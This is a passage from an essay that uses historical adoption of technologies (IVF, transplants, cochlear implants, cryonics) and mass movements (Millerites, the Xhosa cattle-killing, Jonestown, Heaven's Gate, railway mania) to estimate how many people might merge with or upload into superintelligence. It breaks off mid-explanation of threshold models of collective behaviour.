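For three years, a company could hardly tell from its sales whether a fifth of the population or most of it would eventually buy the product. Healthy people might also be much slower to volunteer for brain surgery than to buy a new kind of television. If p were only 0.001 in the first example, sales would peak after about 16 years, but the ceiling would still be 20% of the population. The long-run forecast therefore depends on whether people who say no today would change their minds after seeing the technology in use.

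### In vitro fertilisation

IVF is the favourite example of people changing their minds. Ronald Bailey's *From Yuck to Yippee!* (Reason, 2010) cites a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans believed that producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first such baby, was born on 25 July 1978. Gallup and Harris polled Americans less than two weeks later, and the US government's Ethics Advisory Board reprinted the results in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). In Gallup's poll, 60% favoured the procedure and 27% opposed it, while 53% said they would use it if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one, and 36% said they would not. Harris interviewed 1,501 women, of whom 52% approved and 24% disapproved.

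Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, describe a "sharp turn in public opinion" about IVF. But the Center for Genetics and Society argues in *Happy Birthday Louise* that the public was fascinated by IVF and approved of it from the start, so people who expect the public to get used to cloning and "designer babies" are rewriting history.

The polls don't show whether the birth changed people's minds. The 1969 and 1978 questions are not equivalent, because a person can think something is against God's will and still not want to deny it to a childless couple. Gallup also reminded its respondents that the operation would let a husband and wife have a child "when otherwise it would be impossible", and the only objection it mentioned was that some people found it "not natural". Opinion may also have shifted well before the birth, since the polls were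 nine years apart. The 1978 results do show that a majority approved almost as soon as there was a real baby to consider. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that 93% of Gallup's 2,684 respondents had heard of the baby.

Of the people who could explain the procedure correctly, 75% approved of it, compared with 53% of those who could not. Education may explain some of this difference, since graduates were more likely both to understand the procedure and to approve of it. But people who know more about a technology do not always support it more. The Americans who knew most about current AI were the most opposed to superhuman AI.

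The women in the Harris poll also attached conditions. While 85% thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, only 21% would allow it for unmarried couples and 11% for lesbians or homosexuals. Most (63%) would have prohibited it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects. Some of these limits did not last in practice. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports that same-sex couples and single women account for around 17% of IVF cycles in Australia.

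The baby's health probably mattered a great deal to the acceptance of IVF. *A Baby Named Louise* reports that doctors did more than 60 tests on Brown in her first days, and that the newspaper group with exclusive rights to the story would pay in full only if she had no serious disability. She also appeared naked in a television documentary to prove that nobody was hiding anything. *Looking into the Test Tube* argues that seeing her in the documentary led viewers to associate IVF with happiness and family life rather than with science-fiction nightmares about scientists. This is a very strong example of Rogers's visibility. The first uploaded person could also appear on television, but no number of tests would prove to sceptical viewers that the upload was conscious.

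In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that approval of IVF for infertile married couples continued to rise, from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. In the United States, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable in 2024 and 10% considered it wrong. People can accept a technology without accepting everything it involves. In the same poll, 49% called destroying the embryos left over from IVF moral, and 43% disagreed.

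Approving of IVF is very different from using it, however. Lyne gives an estimate of 13 to 17 million IVF babies born by 2024. About six billion babies were born worldwide in that period, so IVF accounts for less than 0.3% of them. Even in Australia, where public funding makes IVF easier to afford, it accounts for only one birth in 16. Most people never need IVF, and many who do can't get it. Its history is good evidence that the public may quickly permit a technology that once seemed unnatural. It is weaker evidence that large numbers of people would choose to merge with superintelligence, because merging does not meet a need as old and widespread as the wish for a child.

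### Heart transplants and cochlear implants

The South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted the first human heart in December 1967, and the patient lived for 18 days. Surgeons around the world carried out about a hundred more transplants in 1968, but most of the patients died within months and nearly all the teams soon stopped. Transplants became common only in the 1980s, after the drug cyclosporine made it easier to stop the body from rejecting the new heart. American surgeons now perform more than 4,500 a year. How well the operation worked seems to have affected its adoption more than old beliefs about the heart as the seat of the self.

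Barnard explained why patients agreed to such odds by comparing them to a man chased by a lion to the bank of a river full of crocodiles. The man will jump in and hope to reach the other side, but he would never do so without the lion. Destructive uploading might also find its first volunteers among people who were about to die. Early failures could then stop it for years, as they stopped transplants, unless the failures were impossible to detect.

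Cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, met organised opposition from many of the people they were meant to help. Many Deaf people see themselves as a community with its own language, not as patients. When US regulators approved the implants for children in 1990, the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision. It argued that parents and surgeons were experimenting on children who could not consent, and members feared that sign language would die out. In 2000 the association accepted implants as one option among several.

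Surgeons had fitted about a million cochlear implants by 2022. Tom Humphries and colleagues estimated in 2012 that about 80% of children born deaf in rich countries received one, but fewer than a tenth of eligible American adults have one. Cost and a lack of referrals explain some of the gap. Also, more than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who mostly want a child who can hear as they do. Because parents made the decision, the implants spread even though most opponents still objected to them.

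Something similar could happen with enhancement. Adults who refused a brain implant for themselves might still want one for a child who would otherwise fall behind at school, and the child would grow up regarding it as normal. But cochlear implants restore an ability that most parents have, whereas parents without a brain implant would be giving their child an ability they had never had.

### Where acceptance did not come

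Bailey's article deals mostly with technologies that were successfully adopted. It describes how selling contraceptives was once a crime in the United States, and how in 1958 an Archbishop of Canterbury wanted to make artificial insemination a crime. By 2010, 86% of Americans thought the availability of the contraceptive pill was good for society. Bailey predicts that the public will also accept human cloning once the first healthy clone is born.

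Polls gave little sign of this. Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998) found that 86% of 1,031 Americans disapproved of cloning to let parents have a twin of their child later, while 13% approved. The Center for Genetics and Society records another poll in which 74% thought human cloning was against God's will and 7% said they would clone themselves. Reason's *Should "Moral Vertigo" Make Biotech Fall Over?* reports around 90% opposition in most polls, but dismisses them as "barely worth minding" because the 1969 poll on IVF had been such a bad guide.

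Bailey's prediction remains untested because nobody has yet produced a verified human clone. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning after Dolly the sheep, and no healthy cloned baby has appeared on television to change anyone's mind. Opposition can keep acceptance low by preventing the event that would raise it, which counts against using IVF as a model. There was also little demand to push against the bans, because cloning offers most people nothing they want that they can't get another way. Demand for merger could be much higher if implants gave people an advantage at work.

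People may object to new uses of a technique even after it has long been familiar. Parents can use IVF to choose a child's sex by testing embryos before a doctor transfers one. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* found that around two thirds of respondents disapproved of this in both 2007 and 2016, and that the share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%. By then IVF had been available in Australia for a generation, and most Australians supported it for infertile couples. People may likewise become comfortable with brain implants for paralysed patients but still object to them for healthy people.

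People sometimes consume a product they dislike, as they do with genetically modified food. In a Pew survey of 20 countries published in 2020, a median of 48% thought such food was unsafe and 13% thought it was safe. Yet more than 90% of the maize and soybeans that American farmers plant are genetically modified. Farmers and food companies chose to use these crops, and shoppers rarely notice them in the ingredients. In the European Union, where retailers and governments responded to public hostility, farmers grow almost no modified crops, although they feed their animals large quantities of imported modified soy. Opposition worked best where consumers could see what they were buying. AI might gradually take over more of people's decisions without their noticing, though they could hardly overlook an operation on their own brain.

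### A direct test of imitation

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of seeing other people adopt something. Meyer and colleagues tested a small part of this effect in an experiment with 6,823 Americans. They asked participants how likely they would be to use one of three services to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%: editing an embryo's genes, choosing among embryos by genetic score, or enrolling the child in an entrance exam course. Participants had to assume that the service was free, that the genetic options were safe, and that they were already using IVF. Some read that one in ten people in their position used the service, and others read that nine in ten did.

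| Service | Average likelihood of using it | Increase when nine in ten others used it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing genes | 34% | 4 points |
| Choosing embryos | 43% | 5 points |
| Exam course | 69% | 4 points |

An 80-point increase in other people's use therefore raised willingness by at most 5 points, or about 0.06 points per point of adoption. If a 20% ceiling on implant adoption rose at that rate as people got implants, it would settle at 20 ÷ (1 − 0.06), or about 21%.

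This is probably too low, because one sentence about strangers would influence people much less than years of working with colleagues who have implants. The participants also had no competitors, whereas in real life children compete for college places. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that people will want something just because they hear it is popular.

Younger people were more willing to use the genetic services, though they were no more likely to find them morally acceptable. People under 35 put their chance of using gene editing at 41% on average. Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because younger people are the most likely to be having children. Polls of all adults may therefore underestimate demand among people in a position to use a technology.

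### Using AI while disliking it

Americans have adopted AI quickly while growing more pessimistic about it. In Quinnipiac University polls from April 2025 and March 2026, the share who said they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44% to 55%.

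Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI in general did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share was already 40% in 2023, so the long-term change is less clear than it appears from Quinnipiac's figures. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%.

The evidence that AI use is still growing is also weaker than it looks. Quinnipiac asked whether people had used AI for various purposes, and someone who has done so once can keep answering yes. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a panel of about 1,300 adults how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share who did so almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who never did rose from 16% to 21%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain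 these changes. School and university holidays may explain some of the fall, but near-daily use also fell among people aged 65 and over, from 17% to 11%. Opinion of AI did not worsen over the same months, as the share who expected it to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%.

Nearly four in five adults had used AI in the past month, despite widespread dislike of it. That dislike may still have limited use, since 54% of people who hadn't used AI expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. The difference could also be because using AI improves people's opinion of it.

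People also seem happier to add AI to what they have than to replace anything with it. Quinnipiac asked Americans to imagine an AI proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. 81% wanted to rely on both the AI and a human, 14% on a human alone, and 3% on the AI alone. If people do prefer adding to replacing, they should find implants easier to accept than uploading.

### Who has taken the first steps

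Very few people have an implanted brain-computer interface. Neuralink announced in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials, up from 12 the previous September. Synchron, a competitor whose device reaches the brain through a blood vessel, had implanted it in ten people by 2025. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 participants in trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces across all research groups up to the end of 2023. The total has since grown, but the implants are still experimental treatments. Nearly all the participants have lost the ability to move or speak because of a spinal injury, a stroke or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerves that control muscles.

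Many more sick people accept brain surgery when the benefit is well established. Well over 100,000 people have received deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions. These devices do not speed up thinking by connecting the brain to a computer.

The neurologist Phil Kennedy is a rare example of a healthy person who volunteered for a brain implant. In 2014 he paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his brain because he wanted data for his research. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and doctors removed most of the equipment within weeks. It is hard to judge demand from one volunteer, and the lack of others is little evidence of low demand because regulators do not allow companies to sell brain implants to healthy people.

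Healthy adults can buy a microchip, about the size of a grain of rice, that is implanted in the hand and opens doors or makes payments. No official count exists, but press reports from 2018 suggested that about 4,000 Swedes had one, or one in every 2,500. In a 2021 survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain and the European Union for Marqeta, a payments company, 51% said they would consider a chip for payments. By 2022, Walletmor, a seller of such chips, had sold just over 500.

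The chips offer little that a phone or bank card does not, so they have little of what Rogers calls relative advantage. Uptake was higher at Three Square Market, a technology company in Wisconsin, where about 40 of roughly 85 employees accepted free chips offered at a party in 2017. The company hoped to sell the technology, so its staff were hardly typical, but the episode suggests uptake can be far higher in a small group where the chip is free and colleagues are getting one too.

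Cryonics is the closest parallel to uploading at the end of life, since customers pay for an uncertain chance to live again. The two largest organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, each store roughly 250 people and together have between 3,000 and 4,000 living members. *My hobby* describes a poll in which 27% of Americans favoured cryonic preservation, which would be about 72 million adults. Even if every member were American, fewer than one in 18,000 of those adults would have signed up with either organisation.

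Cost can't explain a gap that large. Preservation costs from about $28,000 to more than $200,000, but members usually pay through life insurance, which a young person can buy for a modest monthly premium. Many people presumably doubt that revival will work. Others may never have looked into preservation, or may keep putting off a decision that means thinking about their own death.

If uploading were no more popular than cryonics, a few dozen dying Americans would choose it each year, compared with the million or more implied by Thornton's survey. The actual number could be anywhere between the two, depending largely on how convincing the first uploads were.

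## What mass movements and false alarms show

People who get implants or use IVF undergo a medical procedure and then carry on with their lives. Some religious movements have asked much more of their members, who have abandoned farms, destroyed their own food or killed themselves because they expected something far better to follow. These movements are the closest historical parallel to large numbers of people leaving biological life. Financial manias and public scares show how excitement and fear spread among people who don't share a creed.

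### The Millerites, 1844

William Miller, a farmer on the Vermont-New York border, taught himself to interpret the Bible after serving in the War of 1812. According to a verse in the Book of Daniel, "the sanctuary" will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took the days to mean years and counted from a Persian decree of 457 BC. He concluded that Christ would return in about 1843 (2,300 − 457), gather the righteous and cleanse the earth with fire.

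Miller was mainly a small-town sensation until Joshua Himes, a Boston pastor and campaigner, took over his publicity. The historian Benjamin Baker reports in *The Year of Jubilee is Come* (2023) that Himes's operation distributed about four million publications in four years. When the first deadline passed, Miller's followers settled on a new date, 22 October 1844. According to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*, more people than ever then seemed to expect the end.

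Miller put the number of believers at about 50,000 in spring 1844, or roughly one American in 400. A later historian guessed that another million half expected him to be right. Baker thinks the true number cannot be known, because Millerites belonged to many churches and anyone could believe without saying so.

Hard times probably helped the movement grow. A financial panic in 1837 had led to years of economic trouble, and Baker argues that black Americans turned to Miller because politics and the churches had failed to free them. A Millerite preacher who lectured in Washington in 1843 wrote that black listeners saw the second coming as "the only hope they have of deliverance". But most people who lived through the same troubles did not become Millerites.

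The believers joined voluntarily and lived among neighbours who disagreed with them, though they became more cut off toward the end. Andrew Taylor's *Origins of Millerite Separatism* describes a sermon in summer 1843 that urged them to leave their churches.

American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* reports that many believers gave away or abandoned their property and that some let their crops go to ruin. The best-known stories, that they waited in graveyards in white robes, are doubtful. Land (1994), in *The Historians and the Millerites*, explains that a popular 1924 book, based partly on second-hand memories, spread these stories into school textbooks. An Adventist editor rejected the stories in 1944, but he was openly defending the movement, and a later historian accused him of sometimes deliberately misinterpreting evidence.

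When nothing happened on 22 October, most of Miller's followers lost their faith in him. A minority founded new churches, including the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. The Millerites had expected to be alive when Christ returned, so they never had to decide whether to die for their belief.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57

The Xhosa, a people of what is now the Eastern Cape in South Africa, lost far more. In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse began to prophesy that the dead would rise if the Xhosa killed their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped sowing. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that the Xhosa slaughtered 400,000 cattle and that 40,000 people starved to death. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food. The colonial government then gave away almost all their remaining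 land.

Nongqawuse promised the Xhosa healthy new cattle and plenty of everything. Believers expected the old to become young and the blind to see. Nobody had asked them to die, and they thought they were making a brief sacrifice for a much better life on earth.

They were also desperate. Between 1850 and 1853 they had lost a war in which British troops burned their crops and took their cattle. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a Dutch ship in 1853, then killed as many as 100,000 of their animals. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle.

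*'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) compares the chiefdoms to see how much lungsickness, a cattle disease, mattered. The disease never reached the herds of Chief Anta, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that refused entirely to take part in the killing. Chief Feni opposed it until April 1857, then joined in when his own cattle fell ill, although the prophecies had already failed several times. The Mfengu, allies of the British, reportedly lost 90% or more of their cattle, but almost all refused to take part. Peires concludes that the disease was necessary for the movement but did not cause it alone.

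Social pressure also led many people to kill their cattle. Believers called themselves "soft", which in Xhosa suggested a willingness to put the community before oneself, and called those who refused "hard", meaning stingy or disloyal. They believed the new cattle could not rise until the last old one was dead, so anyone who kept a cow was holding back everyone else's reward. The first date, in August 1856, passed without a miracle, and so did others in November, January and February. After each one, believers blamed the people who had refused and pressed them harder.

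Some men killed their cattle because relatives threatened them with spears. Wives left husbands who insisted on planting. Gxabagxaba, a councillor to the Xhosa king, killed his herd out of obedience, though he said he did not believe the prophecy. The number of people who took part therefore overstates the number who were convinced.

Peires's own estimate of participation is also uncertain. He calculated that at least 85% of men in the seven worst-hit chiefdoms of British-ruled territory were believers from the fact that only about 17% remained there at the end of 1857. This treats nearly everyone who left as a believer, although famine could have driven out some unbelievers too. His 1987 article also extends the 85% to all Xhosa men.

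Some South Africans reject the emphasis on prophecy. The historian JJ Klaas argues in eNCA's *Colonial narratives* that the cattle-killing was an attempt to stop the disease, and Daily Maverick (2025) makes a similar case. This explains part of what happened, since people were already slaughtering threatened herds before Nongqawuse spoke, but not why they destroyed their corn. Much of the evidence about the corn comes from colonial officials and missionaries, who had reasons to portray the Xhosa as deluded, but Peires also relied on a Xhosa writer who had witnessed the events.

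### Jonestown, 1978

Jim Jones founded Peoples Temple in Indiana in the 1950s and later moved it to California, where its racial equality and practical help attracted several thousand members. By 1978 about 1,000 of them had followed him to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. On 18 November, as a visiting US congressman tried to leave with some defectors, Temple gunmen killed him and four others at an airstrip. Jones told the members still at the settlement that soldiers would come for them and urged them to die together.

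More than 900 people died that day. In the introduction to a 1989 scholarly collection, Rebecca Moore and Fielding McGehee write that more than 200 of them were children, whose parents fed them poisoned punch. They estimate that the group coerced another 50 to 100 adults, and believe that most of the dead took their own lives willingly. By their estimates, at most about 650 people chose to die.

Even 650 may be too high. Armed guards stood around the pavilion, the children died first, and the jungle made escape very difficult. Guyana's chief pathologist, Leslie Mootoo, saw needle marks on some bodies and concluded that most of the victims had been murdered. American pathologists later examined only seven bodies, so nobody can settle the number.

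Jones had also held rehearsals in which his followers drank what he told them was poison, so agreeing to die had become a familiar test of loyalty. On an audio recording from the last day, one woman, Christine Miller, argues that the children deserve to live, and the crowd shouts her down. Several thousand people had belonged to the Temple, and most of those who had stayed in California did not kill themselves.

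### Heaven's Gate, 1997

Heaven's Gate resembles uploading more closely than the other cases, because its members regarded their bodies as vehicles they could leave behind. Its founders, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, originally taught that a spacecraft would carry their followers, alive and in their bodies, to a higher level of existence. After Nettles died of cancer in 1985 and her body stayed on earth, the group came to believe that a person could make the journey without a body.

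In March 1997, Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented mansion near San Diego. They expected to join a spacecraft they associated with the comet Hale-Bopp. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Heaven's Gate Timeline* lists two more suicides, in 1997 and 1998.

The sociologists Robert Balch and David Taylor, in *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides* (2009), count 39 members at the end, down from probably about 200 in the 1970s. Salon's *Anatomy of a mass suicide* (2014), an excerpt from a book on the group, quotes their conclusion that the members made "a deliberate decision" without any outside threat or coercion.

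Other scholars doubt that the decision was fully free. The members had lived apart from the world for years, under rules that discouraged doubt, and they constantly watched each other. Nobody held them prisoner, but leaving would have meant giving up their friends, their work and the beliefs they lived by. Some had been in the group for two decades, and each year left them with less to return to.

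### How large such movements become

The table separates the influences on each group. The ratings of pressure and isolation are judgements.

| | Millerites | Xhosa | Jonestown | Heaven's Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 50,000 believers | About 40,000 starved | More than 900 dead | 39 dead |
| Belief | Christ would return and renew the earth | The dead and healthy cattle would rise | Enemies were coming, so it was better to die | They would get new bodies in a higher world |
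| Social pressure | Moderate, from other believers | Intense, from relatives and neighbours | Intense, with rehearsals | Strong, from a shared routine |
| Isolation | Low | Low | Extreme | High |
| Prior distress | Economic trouble, and slavery for some | War, lost land and cattle disease | Poverty and racism for many, fear of attack | None that the whole group shared |
| Force | None | Threats and some violence | Armed guards, murder of children | None known |

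The two movements that attracted tens of thousands of people promised a better life soon and did not ask anyone to die. The two that asked for death were much smaller. Heaven's Gate was the smallest of all, and the only one where people chose death without being forced or driven to it by a shared disaster.

The Old Believers are a partial exception. They rejected changes to Russian Orthodox worship, and in the late seventeenth century groups of them burned themselves to death. Historians estimate that as many as about 20,000 died over two decades. But the state was persecuting them, soldiers were often approaching when they lit the fires, and the deaths were spread across many separate communities. Thousands of people may choose death when they think the alternative is capture by the Antichrist's army, but we can infer little from this about how many would choose it in the hope of something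 better than a tolerable life.

These cases also make extreme acts look much more common among believers than they are, because people remember the movements that ended horribly. Scholars have catalogued thousands of new religious movements, and only a handful have ended in mass suicide.

The same bias makes it easy to overlook people who give up a great deal quietly. The Catholic Church has roughly 600,000 religious sisters, who have renounced marriage and personal wealth in the hope of a life after death. They far outnumber the people who joined any of the four movements, but they are fewer than one in 2,000 Catholics, even though the Church is ancient, respected and can recruit worldwide. Sisters also stay alive, can try the life before taking final vows, and can leave. A movement that offered none of these protections would presumably attract a smaller share.

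### When a prophecy fails

For decades, psychologists taught that a failed prophecy can make believers more committed. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences.

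No saucer came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Festinger and his colleagues reported that the believers, who had previously avoided publicity, now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. The researchers attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. People who had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy could reduce their discomfort by persuading others that it had been right.

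The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to Bunk, a history website. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly used them to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it.

The group had sought converts well before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent a warning to editors in August 1954. Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine, although the book claimed that apparently nobody had published it. The researchers' own notes describe Laughead and others vigorously trying to convince five visiting teenagers that they were among the chosen. After the prediction failed, an observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruitment. The group soon broke up, and Martin did not defend the prediction in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

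The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts had gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the membership.

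Kelly goes too far in saying that belief simply died. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the aliens to collect her physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. They were reinterpreting the prediction rather than admitting it was wrong, which is one of the responses dissonance theory predicts. Both went on believing in messages from space. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their belief in UFOs deepened.

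Other cases do not support the original claim either. Kelly cites studies of a Baha'i group and of Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions reduced membership, enthusiasm or recruitment. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a group of Pentecostals who spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear war. The Pentecostals came out with their faith intact but did not try to convert anyone. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly concludes that the most common outcome is that the group ends, and that scholars had missed this because groups that survive are easier to study. Movements do better if their prophecy rests on an authority that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than if it rests on one person's visions.

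Some people who have sacrificed a lot will find reasons to keep believing, especially if other believers support them and the belief is vague enough to reinterpret. A movement can even grow after a failed prediction when its leaders have another date to offer, as the Millerite movement did in 1844. But there is no good evidence that failure usually strengthens a movement. If early attempts at uploading visibly failed, a core of enthusiasts would probably keep going after most of the public had lost interest.

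### The railway mania

Enthusiasm can also spread without a prophet, when people see their neighbours getting rich. The price of British railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845. Clergymen, widows and shopkeepers bought them alongside professional investors, as did Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. In 1846 Parliament passed more than 250 acts authorising new lines. By 1850 the shares had lost about two thirds of their peak value, and about a third of the railways Parliament had authorised were never built.

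Investors usually paid a deposit of only about a tenth of a share's price, and the company demanded the rest in instalments as construction went on. By the time prices fell, many had therefore promised far more than they could easily pay. People could commit themselves to merging with superintelligence in similar steps. A worker might accept a free wearable device, reorganise a career around it, and later find that keeping up requires an implant.

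The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who has studied the mania, argues that investors ignored clear evidence that there would be too few passengers to justify the cost. His account suggests that people may not examine a new technology carefully even when money is at stake. Imitation may have had a stronger effect here than in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues because investors could see people they knew making profits. In that experiment, reading that nine in ten people used a genetic service barely raised interest.

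But the railways themselves were useful. Britain had about 6,000 miles of track by 1850, after the craze for railway shares had collapsed, and people who had lost their savings still travelled by train. Similarly, a crash in the shares of brain implant companies would show that investors had expected too much, but the implants might still spread.

### Why panic is rare

Films about the arrival of a superior intelligence usually show crowds running through the streets. The standard real-life example is Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins. The next day, newspapers reported panic across the United States.

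The psychologist Hadley Cantril later gave the story academic support. Using a poll taken about six weeks after the broadcast, he estimated that six million people had heard it, that 28% of them had taken it for news, and that 70% of those, or about 1.2 million people, had been frightened. But someone can be frightened without fleeing. Newspapers had also made the broadcast so famous by the time of the poll that some people may have wrongly remembered hearing it. Cantril's detailed interviews covered only 135 people, most of whom he chose because the broadcast had upset them.

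Later historians found a much smaller reaction. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed out in 2013 that a ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. They suggest that newspapers exaggerated the panic partly because radio was taking their advertising. A. Brad Schwartz read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners sent to Welles and to the broadcasting regulator. About 27% came from people who had been frightened or had seen others panic. Some of the frightened listeners thought the invaders were German.

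A 1949 radio adaptation of *The War of the Worlds* in Quito, Ecuador, led to its worst damage after listeners learned that the invasion was fictional. Many had taken to the streets in fear, and a mob angry at the deception then set fire to the building that housed the radio station. At least six people died.

Disaster researchers have reached similar conclusions about fires, floods and bombings. Enrico Quarantelli, who began interviewing survivors in the 1950s, found that people in danger look for information, search for their families and help strangers. They rarely flee without regard for others. John Drury and colleagues studied accounts by survivors of the 2005 London bombings, who described far more help than selfishness. People who behaved badly might have been less willing to talk, but witnesses would not have had the same reason to keep quiet about them.

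Quarantelli thought panic was most likely when people believed they could still escape but that the way out was closing. This is why bank runs are common but stampedes are rare. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. They had good reason to hurry because the last in the queue might get nothing. A rumour that only the first million people could merge safely with a superintelligence might give people the same reason to rush, though news of the superintelligence would not by itself.

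Widespread fear of AI has so far resembled the fear that disaster researchers describe. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, most Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but people kept going to work. There is no obvious way to escape danger from AI, so worried people have mostly responded by voicing opinions and demanding rules.

### Reactions to life beyond Earth

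Psychologists have also studied how people would respond to the discovery of extraterrestrial life, which might also make humans feel less special. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, Jung Yul Kwon and colleagues (2018) used software to count emotional words in news reports about possible signs of alien life, such as the discovery of pulsars and a Martian meteorite that seemed to contain fossil microbes. The reports contained more positive words than negative ones.

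They then asked roughly 500 American online volunteers to imagine that scientists had found alien microbes and describe how they and humanity would react. In a third study, volunteers read a real newspaper article about the meteorite, with its date removed, or one about scientists creating synthetic life. The descriptions were again more positive than negative, and more clearly so for alien life than for synthetic life.

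Microbes on another planet cannot take anyone's job or control anyone, so reactions to them are weak evidence about superintelligence. The software also counts words, so it can miss irony or unease. The comparison with synthetic life is more relevant because it suggests that people feel somewhat less positive about life made by humans than about life they discover. But the volunteers were positive about both, whereas most Americans oppose building superintelligence. Novelty alone is therefore unlikely to explain their opposition.

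Intelligent aliens would be a better comparison. In 1835 the New York *Sun* reported that an astronomer had seen winged people on the Moon. Many readers apparently believed it and bought more newspapers. The theologian Ted Peters surveyed more than 1,300 people about how the discovery of intelligent aliens would affect religion. Most believers thought their own faith would survive, while non-religious people were more likely to predict a crisis for believers. As with life extension and brain chips, people's predictions about how others would react didn't match what those others said about themselves.

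### Where the comparison with superintelligence holds

The Xhosa case is the most relevant to a large population, because it shows that ordinary people may destroy what they live on when they have already lost much of it and someone promises to restore it. If AI took away people's work and status, and a company then offered merger as a way to recover them, far more people might accept than today's polls suggest. The pressure to merge would be greater if the benefits depended on everyone joining, because believers would have a reason to blame those who refused.

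How many people would upload may depend on whether they see it as dying. Those who expect to survive would be making the kind of choice that the Millerites and the Xhosa thought they were making. Heaven's Gate shows that this expectation is not enough by itself to draw many people, because its members also expected to go on living and very few people followed them. Unlike those members, people who uploaded could contact others afterward, which might persuade some who would not believe a prophet.

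The ability to call home also removes the visible evidence of failure that ended the other movements. The Millerites knew their prediction was wrong when the sun rose on 23 October, and the Xhosa knew theirs was wrong when no cattle came out of the ground. If uploading destroyed the person and left a convincing copy, no similar event would reveal the failure, and the number of people uploading could keep growing even though everyone who had uploaded was dead.

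The people and institutions offering merger would differ too. Miller, Jones and Applewhite worked against the established churches or the authorities, which limited how many people trusted them. The small churches that worship AI also lack official backing. Merger would more likely come from large companies, with doctors performing it and perhaps regulators approving it, so people who would never join a sect might accept the same promise from a hospital.

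## How a reluctant population could still leave biological life

Even with support from hospitals and regulators, merger might attract only a minority at first. Many more people could still merge eventually, because a society can reach an outcome that most of its members never wanted. People may merge because others do or because they fear falling behind. A few volunteers may also copy themselves until they outnumber everyone else.

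### How a few joiners can bring in everyone

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the American sociologist Granovetter (1978) explained how two nearly identical groups can behave in completely different ways. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

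If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act. A newspaper would call the crowd that rioted radicals and this one solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

- r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t.
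- F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower.

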